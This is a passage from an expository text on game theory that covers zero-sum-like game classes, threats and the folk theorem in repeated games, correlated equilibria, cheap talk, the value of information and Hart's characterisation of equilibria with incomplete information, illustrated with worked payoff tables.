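The prisoner's dilemma is not strictly competitive, since both players prefer being soft together to being tough together. It is, however, almost strictly competitive, a wider class that Aumann introduced in 1961 and that *Essays on Game Theory and its Application to Social Discrimination and Segregation* (Raychaudhuri, 1994) describes and extends. In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can raise their own payoff by switching strategies. In a twisted equilibrium, no player can lower the other's payoff by switching. A game is almost strictly competitive if some pair of strategies is an equilibrium in both senses and the two kinds of equilibrium have the same set of payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, being tough is always best for oneself and worst for the other player, so both players being tough is the only equilibrium of either kind.

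All equilibria of an almost strictly competitive game have the same payoffs. Each player has at least one "good" strategy, which guarantees that player's equilibrium payoff and keeps the opponent from getting more than the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Any two good strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. However, a player may also have equilibrium strategies that are not good, and these need not be exchangeable.

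Raychaudhuri showed that these results still hold if there are twisted equilibria with other payoffs, as long as every ordinary equilibrium payoff is also a twisted equilibrium payoff. The top-bottom game meets this weaker condition. Top-left is an equilibrium in both senses, while top-right is only a twisted equilibrium and pays (1, 0). All of Alice's strategies are good, but left is Bob's only good strategy. If he plays left, the players are in an equilibrium whatever Alice does, even though the equilibria are not interchangeable.

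Raychaudhuri also applied the idea to games with several moves. In Rosenthal's centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue, and both would benefit if they continued for long enough. Yet in every equilibrium both receive 0, the same payoff as if the first player stopped immediately.

### Strategically zero-sum games

A bonus that depends only on the opponent's action changes a player's payoff but not which of the player's own strategies is best. Moulin and Vial (1978) built a class of games on this fact in *Strategically Zero-Sum Games*. According to Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, Moulin and Vial call two games strategically equivalent if, against every strategy of the opponent, each player ranks their own mixed strategies in the same order in both games. This holds exactly when we can turn one game into the other by multiplying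 each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding such bonuses. A game is strategically zero-sum if it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

The prisoner's dilemma above is an example. It starts from a zero-sum game in which a tough player takes 9 from the other, so the two transfers cancel if both are tough. Adding 1 to each player's payoff if the opponent is soft, and subtracting 1 if the opponent is tough, gives the payoffs in the table.

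A formula in Heyman and Gupta's paper leads to a simple test. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoff tables, there must be a positive number $\gamma$ for which every entry of $A+\gamma B$ is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. In a two-by-two table, this means that the two diagonals have the same sum. For Battle of the Sexes,

$$A+\gamma B=\begin{pmatrix}2+\gamma&0\\0&1+2\gamma\end{pmatrix},$$

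and the diagonals have sums $3+3\gamma$ and 0, which are never equal for a positive $\gamma$. Battle of the Sexes is therefore not strategically zero-sum.

Strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria, so every strategically zero-sum game has interchangeable equilibria. Its equilibrium payoffs can differ, however, because the bonuses can differ from one equilibrium to another. For example, the free-dollar game is strategically equivalent to a game in which all payoffs are 0. *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (2016) points out that the minimax theorem also does not hold in general for this class. In the free-dollar game, Alice can guarantee only 0 but may get 1 in equilibrium.

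Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* extends the exchange property to larger classes of games. A game has the property if it has the same best replies as some zero-sum game, and some other games have it too. Games with the property can have infinitely many equilibrium payoffs, but the players agree about which equilibrium is best. Each of Alice's equilibrium strategies is a best reply to each of Bob's, so they all earn her the same against any given one of his. Her payoff therefore depends only on which equilibrium strategy Bob uses, and his depends only on hers. If each uses the one that is best for the other, both get their highest equilibrium payoff. In the free-dollar game, both do this by giving the dollar. Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, has no equilibrium that is best for both players.

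### A third player who absorbs the balance

We can make any two-player game zero-sum by adding a third player. Suppose we add Carol to Battle of the Sexes. She makes no choices, but loses 3 if Alice and Bob meet and nothing if they do not, so the three payoffs always sum to zero. Alice's and Bob's incentives are unchanged, so the game still has three equilibria with different payoffs, and the equilibrium strategies are still not exchangeable.

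A zero-sum game is therefore guaranteed to have both properties only when it has two players, because one player's loss is then the other's gain. With three players, Bob's loss is a combined gain for Alice and Carol, but Alice may lose as well. If Bob leaves Alice alone at the film, he loses 2, she loses 1 and Carol gains 3.

Carol is a passive player, but the properties can also fail when every two-player interaction is a zero-sum game. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) studies networks in which each player chooses one action and uses it against all their neighbours. A player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these two-player games, and all the players' payoffs sum to zero.

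In one example, Alice can only play heads, while Bob and Carol can each play heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and pays him 1 otherwise. Bob wins 1 from Carol if their coins match and pays her 1 otherwise. If Carol plays heads, Bob gets 0 whatever he does, because he wins one bet and loses the other. In one equilibrium, Carol plays heads and Bob plays tails, so Alice gets −1, Bob 0 and Carol 1. In another, Carol plays heads and Bob tosses a fair coin, so each player's expected payoff is 0.

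Carol gets her best guarantee by tossing a fair coin, but she does not do this in any equilibrium. If she did, Bob would play tails to beat Alice, and Carol would then prefer to play heads.

The exchange property fails in another of Cai and colleagues' examples. Three players sit in a circle, and each wins 1 from the next player if their coins match and pays that player 1 otherwise. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails, because a player who switches alone still wins one bet and loses the other. If one player plays tails from the second equilibrium while the other two play heads from the first, one of those two loses both bets and would win both by switching to tails.

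Some of the two-player theory does carry over to these networks. Cai and colleagues prove that linear programming can find an equilibrium and that any weighted average of two equilibria, taken player by player, is also an equilibrium. Their method adds up the most each player could earn against the others' current strategies. The players' actual payoffs sum to zero, so this total is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every player is already playing a best reply.

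### Opposed interests among many players

The chain of inequalities only compares situations in which one player has switched strategies. In 1992, Kats and Thisse used this observation to define a class of games called unilaterally competitive. In these games, whenever one player switches, the switch leaves that player no worse off exactly when it leaves every other player no better off. The condition does not restrict comparisons in which several players switch at once, and the payoffs can have any sum.

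Both properties hold in unilaterally competitive games with any number of players. *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games* (De Wolf, 1999) gives a short proof. It shows that in any equilibrium, each player's strategy guarantees that player's equilibrium payoff, whatever the others do. Each player therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Any combination of strategies that guarantee these payoffs is also an equilibrium.

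Kats and Thisse also defined a weaker condition, under which the others need not lose anything when one player gains. A player who breaks even by switching must still leave everyone else's payoff unchanged. The equilibrium payoff is still unique, but a strategy that guarantees it may not belong to any equilibrium. De Wolf shows this with a small game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
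| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Top-left is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. Bottom guarantees Alice 0, the same as top, but if she plays it, Bob switches to right and gets 2. His switch doesn't reduce her payoff, so her guarantee doesn't limit his gain.

De Wolf's examples include private contributions to a public good. Suppose three people can each give up to one dollar, and every dollar given is worth 50 cents to each of them. A person who gives a dollar less gains 50 cents and costs each of the others 50 cents, so the game is unilaterally competitive. In the only equilibrium, nobody gives anything and everyone gets 0, although each would get 50 cents if they all gave a dollar.

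## Threats, messages and extra information in zero-sum and general-sum games

The contributors in the public-good game act once, at the same time. Players who meet more than once can also reward and punish each other, and in many games they can observe a common signal, talk beforehand or gather information. All of these can change the equilibrium payoffs of a general-sum game. In a two-player zero-sum game, threats, signals and talk do not change the value, and extra information can change it only in favour of the player who receives it. In each case this is essentially because an optimal strategy guarantees the value against everything the opponent might do, so a player using it can ignore what the opponent threatens, says or knows.

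### A threat in a two-stage game

Alice and Bob play the following game twice and add up their payoffs. After the first stage, each sees what the other did.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The one-stage game has two pure equilibria, up-right and down-middle, and a mixed one with expected payoffs of 2/3 for Alice and 2 for Bob. Bob never plays left in any of them, because he does better by playing middle with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4, whichever row Alice picks. If the players use a one-stage equilibrium at each stage, Alice's total is therefore at most 4.

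Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, describe another equilibrium. The players begin with up-left. If Bob played left, they continue with up-right. Otherwise, they continue with down-middle. Alice gets a total of 10 and Bob gets 13.

No deviation pays. Both continuations are equilibria of the one-stage game, so neither player can gain at the second stage. At the first stage, Alice gets 8 from up and 0 from down, and her choice does not affect what follows. Bob's choice does:

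| Bob's first action | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Bob gives up 7 at the first stage to avoid losing 8 at the second. His first action does not affect the second-stage payoffs, so it matters only because the players have agreed to react to it.

The threat works because the second stage has equilibria that give Bob different payoffs, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Suppose Alice and Bob play two hands of the one-card poker game, with a new deal each time, and Alice threatens to punish him for calling in the first hand. The worst she can do to him in the second hand is win a third of a dollar on average, and she would do that anyway. More generally, the two stages together form one zero-sum game, so the chain of inequalities applies to strategies for the whole game, including those that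 use threats.

### When the players misread each other

Suppose each player misreads the other's action with probability $\varepsilon$. According to Tavafoghi and colleagues, the plan remains an equilibrium only if $\varepsilon\le 1/5$. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the plan fails whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/10. If Bob follows the plan, Alice punishes him by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, so his expected total is $13-10\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/10, this is less than the 12 or more he can get by playing right and then middle.

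Private errors also make Alice less willing to punish. In equilibrium she is certain that Bob played left, so if she sees anything else, she concludes that she misread him. She then expects him to play right at the second stage, so her best reply is up. The plan as described therefore fails for every positive $\varepsilon$ if only Alice knows what she saw.

Both problems are milder if the two players see the same report of Bob's action, even when it is wrong. Suppose a wrong report is equally likely to show either of the other two actions. Bob then gets $13-8\varepsilon$ from playing left and $12+4\varepsilon$ from playing right, so the plan is an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon\le 1/12$.

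Tavafoghi and colleagues doubt that players would use such schemes in complicated, changing environments. The players would have to agree in advance on how to react to events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs, and a small change in what they observe could destroy the agreement.

### The folk theorem

With endless repetition, threats can support a very wide range of payoffs. The result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It uses two conditions on a pair of average payoffs:

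- **Feasible:** the pair is a weighted average of payoff pairs in the one-stage game.
- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least their minmax payoff, the lowest amount to which the opponent can hold them. In the game above, this is 2/3 for Alice and 2 for Bob.

If the players care only about their long-run average payoffs and see all past actions, every feasible and individually rational payoff pair is an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. The players follow a schedule of actions that produces the pair, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to the minmax payoff forever. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, since a player can always secure it.

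With discounting, the theorem requires each player to get strictly more than the minmax payoff and to be patient enough. For example, the players can play up-left in every stage and switch permanently to down-middle if Bob ever deviates. Bob averages 3 if he complies. If he deviates, he gets 10 once and 2 from then on, which averages $10\lambda+2(1-\lambda)=2+8\lambda$. The threat therefore deters him if $\lambda\le 1/8$.

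Permanent down-middle is itself an equilibrium, so the players have no reason to abandon the punishment once it begins. But holding a player to the minmax payoff can leave the punisher worse off than not punishing. Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can support any feasible pair of payoffs that is better for both than some one-stage equilibrium, using only punishments they would be willing to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin later proved the same for all feasible pairs above the minmax payoffs in two-player games, by replacing permanent punishment with punishment for a limited period. With more players, their theorem also requires that the feasible payoffs vary enough to reward those who carry out a punishment without rewarding the player who deserved it.

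If the number of stages is fixed and known, the last stage must have an equilibrium that can serve as a reward. Benoit and Krishna proved a folk theorem for long finite games in which each player has some one-stage equilibrium that gives them more than their minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because its only equilibrium gives each player −1, which is also the minmax payoff. Both players are therefore tough at every stage, for any known number of repetitions. If there is no last stage, both can stay soft when $\lambda\le 2/11$, since a player who turns tough gets 10 once and −1 from then on.

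The same theorem is almost trivial in a zero-sum game. Alice's minmax payoff is the value $v$ and Bob's is $-v$. Every feasible payoff pair sums to zero, so $(v,-v)$ is the only one that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs.

### Shared random signals

In Battle of the Sexes, Alice and Bob could toss a coin that both can see, and go to the concert on heads and the film on tails. Neither would want to deviate after seeing the coin, and each would expect a payoff of 3/2, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. A public coin can only average over existing equilibria. If the players see different parts of a signal, they can sometimes do better.

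Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review what followed. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution $\mu$ and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying when the other obeys. For Alice, this means that for every recommended action $i$ and every alternative $i'$,

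$$\sum_j\mu(i,j)\,u_A(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_j\mu(i,j)\,u_A(i',j),$$

where $u_A$ is her payoff and $j$ runs over Bob's actions. A similar condition holds for Bob. Any ordinary equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two recommendations are independent.

One of Aumann's examples is this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
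| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has three ordinary equilibria, and in the best of them each player gets 14/3, or about 4.67. If the mediator chooses top-left, top-right or bottom-left with equal probability, each player averages $(6+2+7)/3=5$.

- **If the mediator tells Alice to play top,** Bob is equally likely to play left or right. Top earns her 4, bottom 3.5 and centre 1.5.
- **If the mediator tells her to play bottom,** she knows that Bob will play left. Bottom earns her 7, top 6 and centre 0.

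The game is symmetric, so Bob has no reason to disobey either. The arrangement depends on the players not having full information. If Alice learned that the mediator had chosen top-left, she would play bottom and get 7 instead of 6.

Moulin and Vial proposed a weaker requirement, coarse correlated equilibrium. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, explains that the difference lies in when the players commit. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, they decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendations. In a game that Forges and Ray take from Moulin and Vial, this timing matters a great deal:

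| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Bottom is always worse for Alice than top, and once she rules it out, left is always best for Bob. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore top-left, which gives each player 3. If the players can commit in advance to a mediator who picks top-left, centre-middle or bottom-right with equal probability, each gets 4 on average. A player who refuses to commit gets at most 8/3 against an opponent who has committed.

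### Why correlation cannot change the value

Let $\mu$ be a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game with value $v$, and let $w$ be Alice's expected payoff in it. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the frequencies with which the mediator recommends each of Alice's actions and each of Bob's.

1. Alice can ignore the mediator and play an optimal strategy $x^*$. Her choice is then independent of Bob's recommendation, so she faces the mixed strategy $\bar y$ and gets $u(x^*,\bar y)\ge v$. Since she cannot gain by ignoring the mediator, $w\ge v$.
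2. Bob can also ignore the mediator and play an optimal strategy, which holds Alice to at most $v$. Since he cannot gain by this, $w\le v$.

Hence $w=v$. The frequencies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are also optimal strategies. If some strategy earned Alice more than $w$ against $\bar y$, she would use it instead of obeying, so she can earn at most $v$ against $\bar y$. The same reasoning applies to $\bar x$. The players can therefore drop the correlation and still have an equilibrium, as Zhang and Sandholm (2021) note in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*.

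The proof covers games with many stages if $i$ and $j$ are plans for the whole game. It does not apply to the two teammates in an earlier example, who benefit from a shared coin, because their interests are not opposed.

Both steps assume that the players agree on $\mu$. Aumann's original article also allowed signals whose probabilities people may disagree about, such as horse races. Suppose that Alice wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and pays him 1 otherwise. A mediator privately recommends heads or tails to each, and each player thinks both recommendations are equally likely. Alice believes that the two recommendations agree three times in four, while Bob believes that they differ three times in four. Both are then willing to obey, and each expects to win 1/2 from the other, although the game has value 0. Their expectations do not sum to zero even though the payoffs do, as with the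 differing priors in the section on private information.

### Costless messages

Players may also talk without a mediator. Game theorists call this cheap talk if sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and nobody can check whether the message is true. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) group it with situations in which a player's private information matters to others but does not directly affect that player's own current payoff. They note that such games can have both informative and uninformative equilibria.

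For example, suppose that the state is A or B with equal probability and only Alice sees it. She says "A" or "B", and Bob then chooses an action:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| State B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Alice tells the truth and Bob believes her, playing left after "A" and right after "B". She gets 2 and he gets 3. If she lied, she would get 0. In another equilibrium, Alice says "A" in both states and Bob plays middle whatever he hears, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. Bob cannot do better, because left and right would each give him 3/2 on average. Alice cannot do better either, because her message doesn't affect what Bob plays.

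These equilibria are not exchangeable. If Alice tells the truth while Bob ignores her, he would gain by listening. In another equilibrium, "A" means B and "B" means A, and the payoffs are the same as in the truthful one. If Alice uses one of these codes and Bob interprets her messages using the other, both get 0.

In the zero-sum version of this game, Bob's payoffs are the same, but Alice loses whatever he gains. Without messages, Bob plays middle and gets 2. If Alice told him the state, he would get 3 and she would lose 3 instead of 2, so she would prefer to send uninformative messages. If he trusted her messages anyway, she would lie and he would get 0.

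The general argument again relies only on the payoffs each player can guarantee. Suppose a zero-sum game has value $v$ without messages, and let the players talk for as long as they like before or during play.

1. Alice can send messages that do not depend on what she knows, ignore Bob's, and play an optimal strategy of the original game. This guarantees her at least $v$.
2. Bob can do the same, which holds her to at most $v$.

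The value with messages is therefore still $v$. Equilibrium messages may contain some information, but that information cannot help Bob. In the zero-sum version of the example, Alice could send messages that move his belief in state A to 0.6 or 0.4. Middle is his best action for any belief between 1/3 and 2/3, so he would still get 2.

Talk can also fail when interests are only partly opposed. Suppose that Alice gets 2 from left, 1 from middle and 0 from right in both states, while Bob's payoffs are as in the table. Alice is like a seller who wants to make a sale whatever the quality of the goods. If one message made Bob more inclined to play left, Alice would send it in both states, so he cannot rely on it. Bob therefore always plays middle, as he would without messages.

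### Extra information in a zero-sum game

Bob's distrust protects him from misleading messages. He doesn't need to distrust a reliable signal that he receives himself, but his opponent may react to his having it. In a zero-sum game, this reaction can never leave him worse off than he was without the signal. To prove this for Alice, let $v$ be the value of the game before she receives an additional signal.

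1. Before the change, Alice has an optimal strategy that guarantees her $v$ against every strategy of Bob's.
2. She can still use it by ignoring the new signal. Bob has learned nothing new about the state, so he has the same strategies as before, and her guarantee still holds against all of them.
3. The new value is the most that she can guarantee, so it is at least $v$.

If Bob knows that Alice is better informed, he may change his strategy, but step 2 covers every strategy he could switch to. The argument is only about what Alice can guarantee, so her lower value cannot fall even in a game that has no value.

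In the one-stage game with a hidden state, seeing the state doubles Alice's value from 1/4 to 1/2. But when she and Bob repeat that game many times, her long-run value is 1/4 whether or not she knows the state.

Blackwell showed that, for one person deciding alone, one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first source's signals, known as garbling, can reproduce those of the second. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, proved that the same criterion holds for the long-run value of repeated zero-sum games in which only the maximiser receives information.

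A source of information can tell the maximiser which group of states contains the true state. Any assignment of values to such sources is possible in some repeated game, as long as dividing the groups more finely never lowers the value. When one person decides alone, the values must also satisfy other restrictions.

Comparisons are harder if both players receive signals. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two descriptions of who learns what. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, recount a theorem of Pęski for finite games. It states that $\mu$ is at least as good for Alice as $\nu$ in every zero-sum game exactly when garbling Alice's signals in $\mu$ can give the same result as garbling Bob's signals in $\nu$. One direction follows from the proof above. If $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_B$ are the two garblings, then

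$$v(\nu)\ \le\ v(\kappa_B\nu)\ =\ v(\kappa_A\mu)\ \le\ v(\mu),$$

because Alice cannot lose when Bob's signals become noisier and cannot gain when her own do. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the theorem to a broad class of games with infinitely many possible signals and actions.

The unique value of a zero-sum game also lets us measure how much two information structures differ. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) defines the distance between them as the most that replacing one with the other can change the value of a zero-sum game whose payoffs stay within a fixed bound. A general-sum game may have no single equilibrium payoff to compare.

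### When knowing more hurts

In a general-sum game, Alice can still ignore a new signal. But her equilibrium payoff may depend on Bob playing a particular strategy, and he may abandon it once he knows she has the signal. Lehrer and Rosenberg credit Neyman with pointing out in 1991 that a player may refuse information for this reason.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game, from Bassan and colleagues, that shows the effect. Alice guesses whether a card is red or black, and Bob hears her guess before making his own. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

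If neither has seen the card, Bob names the opposite colour to Alice's. Each then has an even chance of winning $6 and expects $3, more than the $2 Bob would get by naming the same colour. If both have seen the card, both name the true colour and get $2 each, so the information makes both of them worse off.

Alice would be worse off even if she alone saw the card, as long as Bob knew she had. If he always contradicted her, she would name the true colour and win $6 every time, so he agrees with her instead and both get $2. That is $1 less than she would expect to get without seeing the card. If she looked at the card in secret, Bob would still contradict her and she would get $6, so the information itself is worth $3 to her.

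Information can hurt its recipient even when the players move simultaneously and no information can leak. The following game is from an exercise answered in *Solution for Problem set 3*, with its small parameter set to 0.1. The two states are equally likely. The table shows state 1, and state 2 is the same with middle and right swapped.

| State 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
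| Down | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Alice plays down, left earns Bob 2, while middle and right each earn him an average of 1.5. If she plays up, left earns him 0.2 and the others 0.15. Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so in the only equilibrium he plays left, she plays down, and both get 2.

Now suppose that Bob learns the state and Alice knows that he does. Right is always his best action in state 1, and middle is always his best action in state 2. Alice would get 0 from down in either case, so she plays up. She gets 1, and Bob's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3. (In the original exercise, Alice knows the state from the start. Both players getting 2 is then still the only pure equilibrium outcome when Bob is uninformed, but there are also mixed equilibria.)

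Bob would like to promise to play left despite what he knows, but Alice cannot rely on the promise because he would do better by breaking it, whichever row she chose. In a zero-sum game, he would not need her to believe him, because ignoring the signal would guarantee him at least his old payoff whatever she did.

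## Repeated general-sum games with private information

When a game is repeated forever and only Alice knows the state, she can send messages through her first few actions. The payoffs from those few stages don't affect her long-run average. A zero-sum game still has a single long-run payoff, $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, but a general-sum game can have many equilibrium payoffs, and concavification only determines how severely the players can punish each other.

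The game follows Aumann and Maschler's model, except that each state $k$ has two payoff matrices, $A^k$ for Alice and $B^k$ for Bob. Alice knows the state when she plays, so we describe her payoff by a list $a$ with one number $a^k$ for each state. Bob's payoff is a single number $\beta$, averaged over the states.

### What each player can secure

Let $u(q)$ be the most Alice can guarantee in the one-stage game with average matrix $\sum_kq^kA^k$, and let $w(q)$ be the most Bob can guarantee with $\sum_kq^kB^k$. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses the zero-sum theory to find the lowest payoffs to which each player can hold the other:

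- **Alice.** Bob can keep her long-run payoff to at most $a^k$ in every state at once exactly when $\sum_kq^ka^k\ge u(q)$ for every belief $q$. He does this with the approachability strategy.
- **Bob.** Alice can hold him to $\operatorname{vex}w(p)$, but no lower. She may have to use her information to do so.

As in the folk theorem, any fixed schedule of actions that gives both players at least these amounts is an equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is non-revealing because Alice follows the same schedule in every state.

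Some games have no non-revealing equilibrium. Suppose that top gives Alice a payoff of 1 in state A and 0 in state B, bottom gives her 0 in A and 1 in B, and Bob's actions do not affect her payoff. She can get 1 in both states by playing top in A and bottom in B. Under any schedule that ignores the state, her payoffs in the two states add up to 1, so she would abandon it in at least one of them.

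### Joint plans

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns therefore let Alice reveal something first. Their joint plan has three parts:

1. **Signals.** In state $k$, Alice draws a signal $s$ with probability $\lambda^k(s)$ and announces it by a code in her first few actions. Bob's belief moves from $p$ to $p_s$.
2. **An agreed way of playing.** After signal $s$, the players follow a schedule in which each pair of actions appears with a fixed frequency. Let $A^k(s)$ be Alice's average payoff from this schedule in state $k$, and $\beta_s$ Bob's average payoff at belief $p_s$.
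3. **Punishments.** If either player departs from the schedule, the other holds them to the levels above from then on.

Renault gives three conditions that make the plan an equilibrium:

- Bob gets at least his secure level after every signal, so $\beta_s\ge\operatorname{vex}w(p_s)$.
- In each state $k$, every signal that Alice might send gives her the same payoff $a^k$, and no other signal would give her more.
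- Alice's payoffs satisfy $\sum_kq^ka^k\ge u(q)$ for every $q$.

The condition on signals is the most demanding. Bob can see when Alice departs from the schedule, but he cannot tell when she sends a signal meant for another state, so he cannot punish her for it. Alice must therefore have no reason to lie. If she randomises between two signals in some state, both must give her the same payoff in that state, or she would always send the better one.

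### A game with two states

Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, gives a table of payoffs in which only Bob's action matters. If we use it for a repeated game, Alice's actions serve only as signals. Her payoff comes first:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| State B | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | −1, 3 | 2, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability Bob assigns to state A. His best column is far left if $p$ is below 1/4, left between 1/4 and 1/2, right between 1/2 and 3/4, and far right above 3/4. He can always secure the payoff of his best column, so he must get at least that much in equilibrium. Suppose the two states are equally likely.

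If Alice reveals nothing, Bob is indifferent between left and right and gets 3.5 from any mixture of them. If he plays each half the time, Alice gets 0 in both states. As his mixture varies, her payoff in A ranges from −1 to 1, and her payoff in B is always the negative of her payoff in A.

If Alice reveals the state, Bob plays far right in state A and far left in state B, which gives her 0 in both states. She could get 2 by claiming to be in the other state, so this is not an equilibrium.

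**If Alice reveals part of her information,** she can do better. Suppose that she sends "high" with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and "low" otherwise. Bob's belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4, where he is again indifferent between two columns. He plays each of them half the time:

| Signal | Bob's belief in A | Bob's columns | Alice in A | Alice in B | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/4 | Far left, left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.75 |
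| High | 3/4 | Right, far right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.75 |

Alice gets 1/2 from either signal in either state, so she is willing to randomise as planned. This depends on Bob's equal mixtures. If he always answered "low" with far left and "high" with far right, he would still get 3.75, but Alice would always send "low" in state A and "high" in state B.

Forges uses the table to explain Bayesian persuasion, in which Alice commits to a reliable test before learning the state. The best test leads to the same two beliefs and also gives her 1/2 on average. But because she cannot falsify the result, Bob does not have to make her indifferent and can answer with far left and far right.

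The repeated game therefore has several equilibrium payoffs, and both players prefer partial revelation to the equilibrium in which Alice gets 0. The strategies of these two equilibria are not exchangeable. If Alice sends informative signals and Bob ignores them, he gets 3.5 but could get 3.75 by responding to them. If she sends uninformative signals and he responds to them, he gets 3 but could get 3.5 by ignoring them.

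### Combining equilibria with a joint coin

The players can also choose between these equilibria at random, without an outside coin. Each independently picks one of two actions, each with probability 1/2. The pairs of actions that count as a match are fixed beforehand. If the players match, they continue with one equilibrium, and otherwise with the other. Neither player can change the odds alone, because the other's random choice makes a match and a mismatch equally likely. Aumann and Maschler called this a jointly controlled lottery. If the players use it to choose between partial revelation and the equilibrium that gives Alice 0, Alice expects 1/4 in each state and Bob expects 3.625.

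### Hart's characterisation

Hart proved that disclosures and joint lotteries are enough to produce every equilibrium payoff. Let $p_n$ be Bob's belief after $n$ steps, and let $a_n$ and $\beta_n$ be the payoffs that Alice and Bob expect from then on. The pair $(a,\beta)$ is an equilibrium payoff at prior $p$ exactly when some random process $(a_n,\beta_n,p_n)$ has these properties:

1. It starts at $(a,\beta,p)$, and at every step its current value is the average of its possible next values.
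2. At every step, either $a_n$ or $p_n$ stays the same.
3. It converges to the payoffs and belief of a non-revealing equilibrium.

Alice may reveal information when $a_n$ stays the same, and the players may hold a joint lottery when $p_n$ stays the same. Hart called such a process a bi-martingale, and Forges calls it a dimartingale. Without property 2, one could average the payoffs and beliefs of non-revealing equilibria in any way, including ways that would give Alice a reason to lie.

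To see why every equilibrium leads to such a process, suppose that Alice moves slightly before Bob at each stage, but he does not see her action until he has moved. Every action she might take in a given state must give her the same expected payoff, or she would switch to the best one without his noticing. Her action can therefore change his belief but not her expected payoff. Bob's action can change her expected payoff, but it cannot change his belief because he does not know the state. Beliefs and expected payoffs are bounded martingales, so they converge, and eventually almost nothing remains to be revealed or decided.

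Conversely, the players can act out any such process. Alice signals when the belief has to change, and the players hold a lottery when her payoff has to change. If the process never ends, they follow a schedule of actions for longer and longer periods between these communications to generate the right payoffs. Both players keep to the schedule because they would be punished for deviating.

### Why one disclosure may not be enough

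*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) points out that in a zero-sum game with a fixed state, Alice has an optimal strategy that reveals information only once. She could produce in one step the same distribution of final beliefs as any sequence of disclosures. A joint lottery would not help either player, because at a given belief all equilibria have the same expected payoff.

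In a general-sum game, two disclosures in a row can also be merged into one, because Alice's payoff in each state stays constant throughout. But a lottery between the two disclosures changes the payoffs she expects, which can make her willing to send a signal that she would not send if she had to disclose everything at once.

For example, suppose the table has a fifth column that gives Alice 1/4 in both states and Bob 6 in A and −4 in B. This column is best for Bob when his belief in A is above 4/5. Suppose also that the prior probability of A is 3/4.

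1. In state A, Alice announces the state with probability 2/3. Otherwise, and always in state B, she sends a second signal, "unclear".
2. If she announces A, Bob plays the fifth column forever and she gets 1/4.
3. If she sends "unclear", his belief falls to 1/2, and they hold a fair joint lottery. On one result, she sends a further signal, "high" or "low", as before, and gets 1/2. On the other, she reveals nothing more and gets 0.

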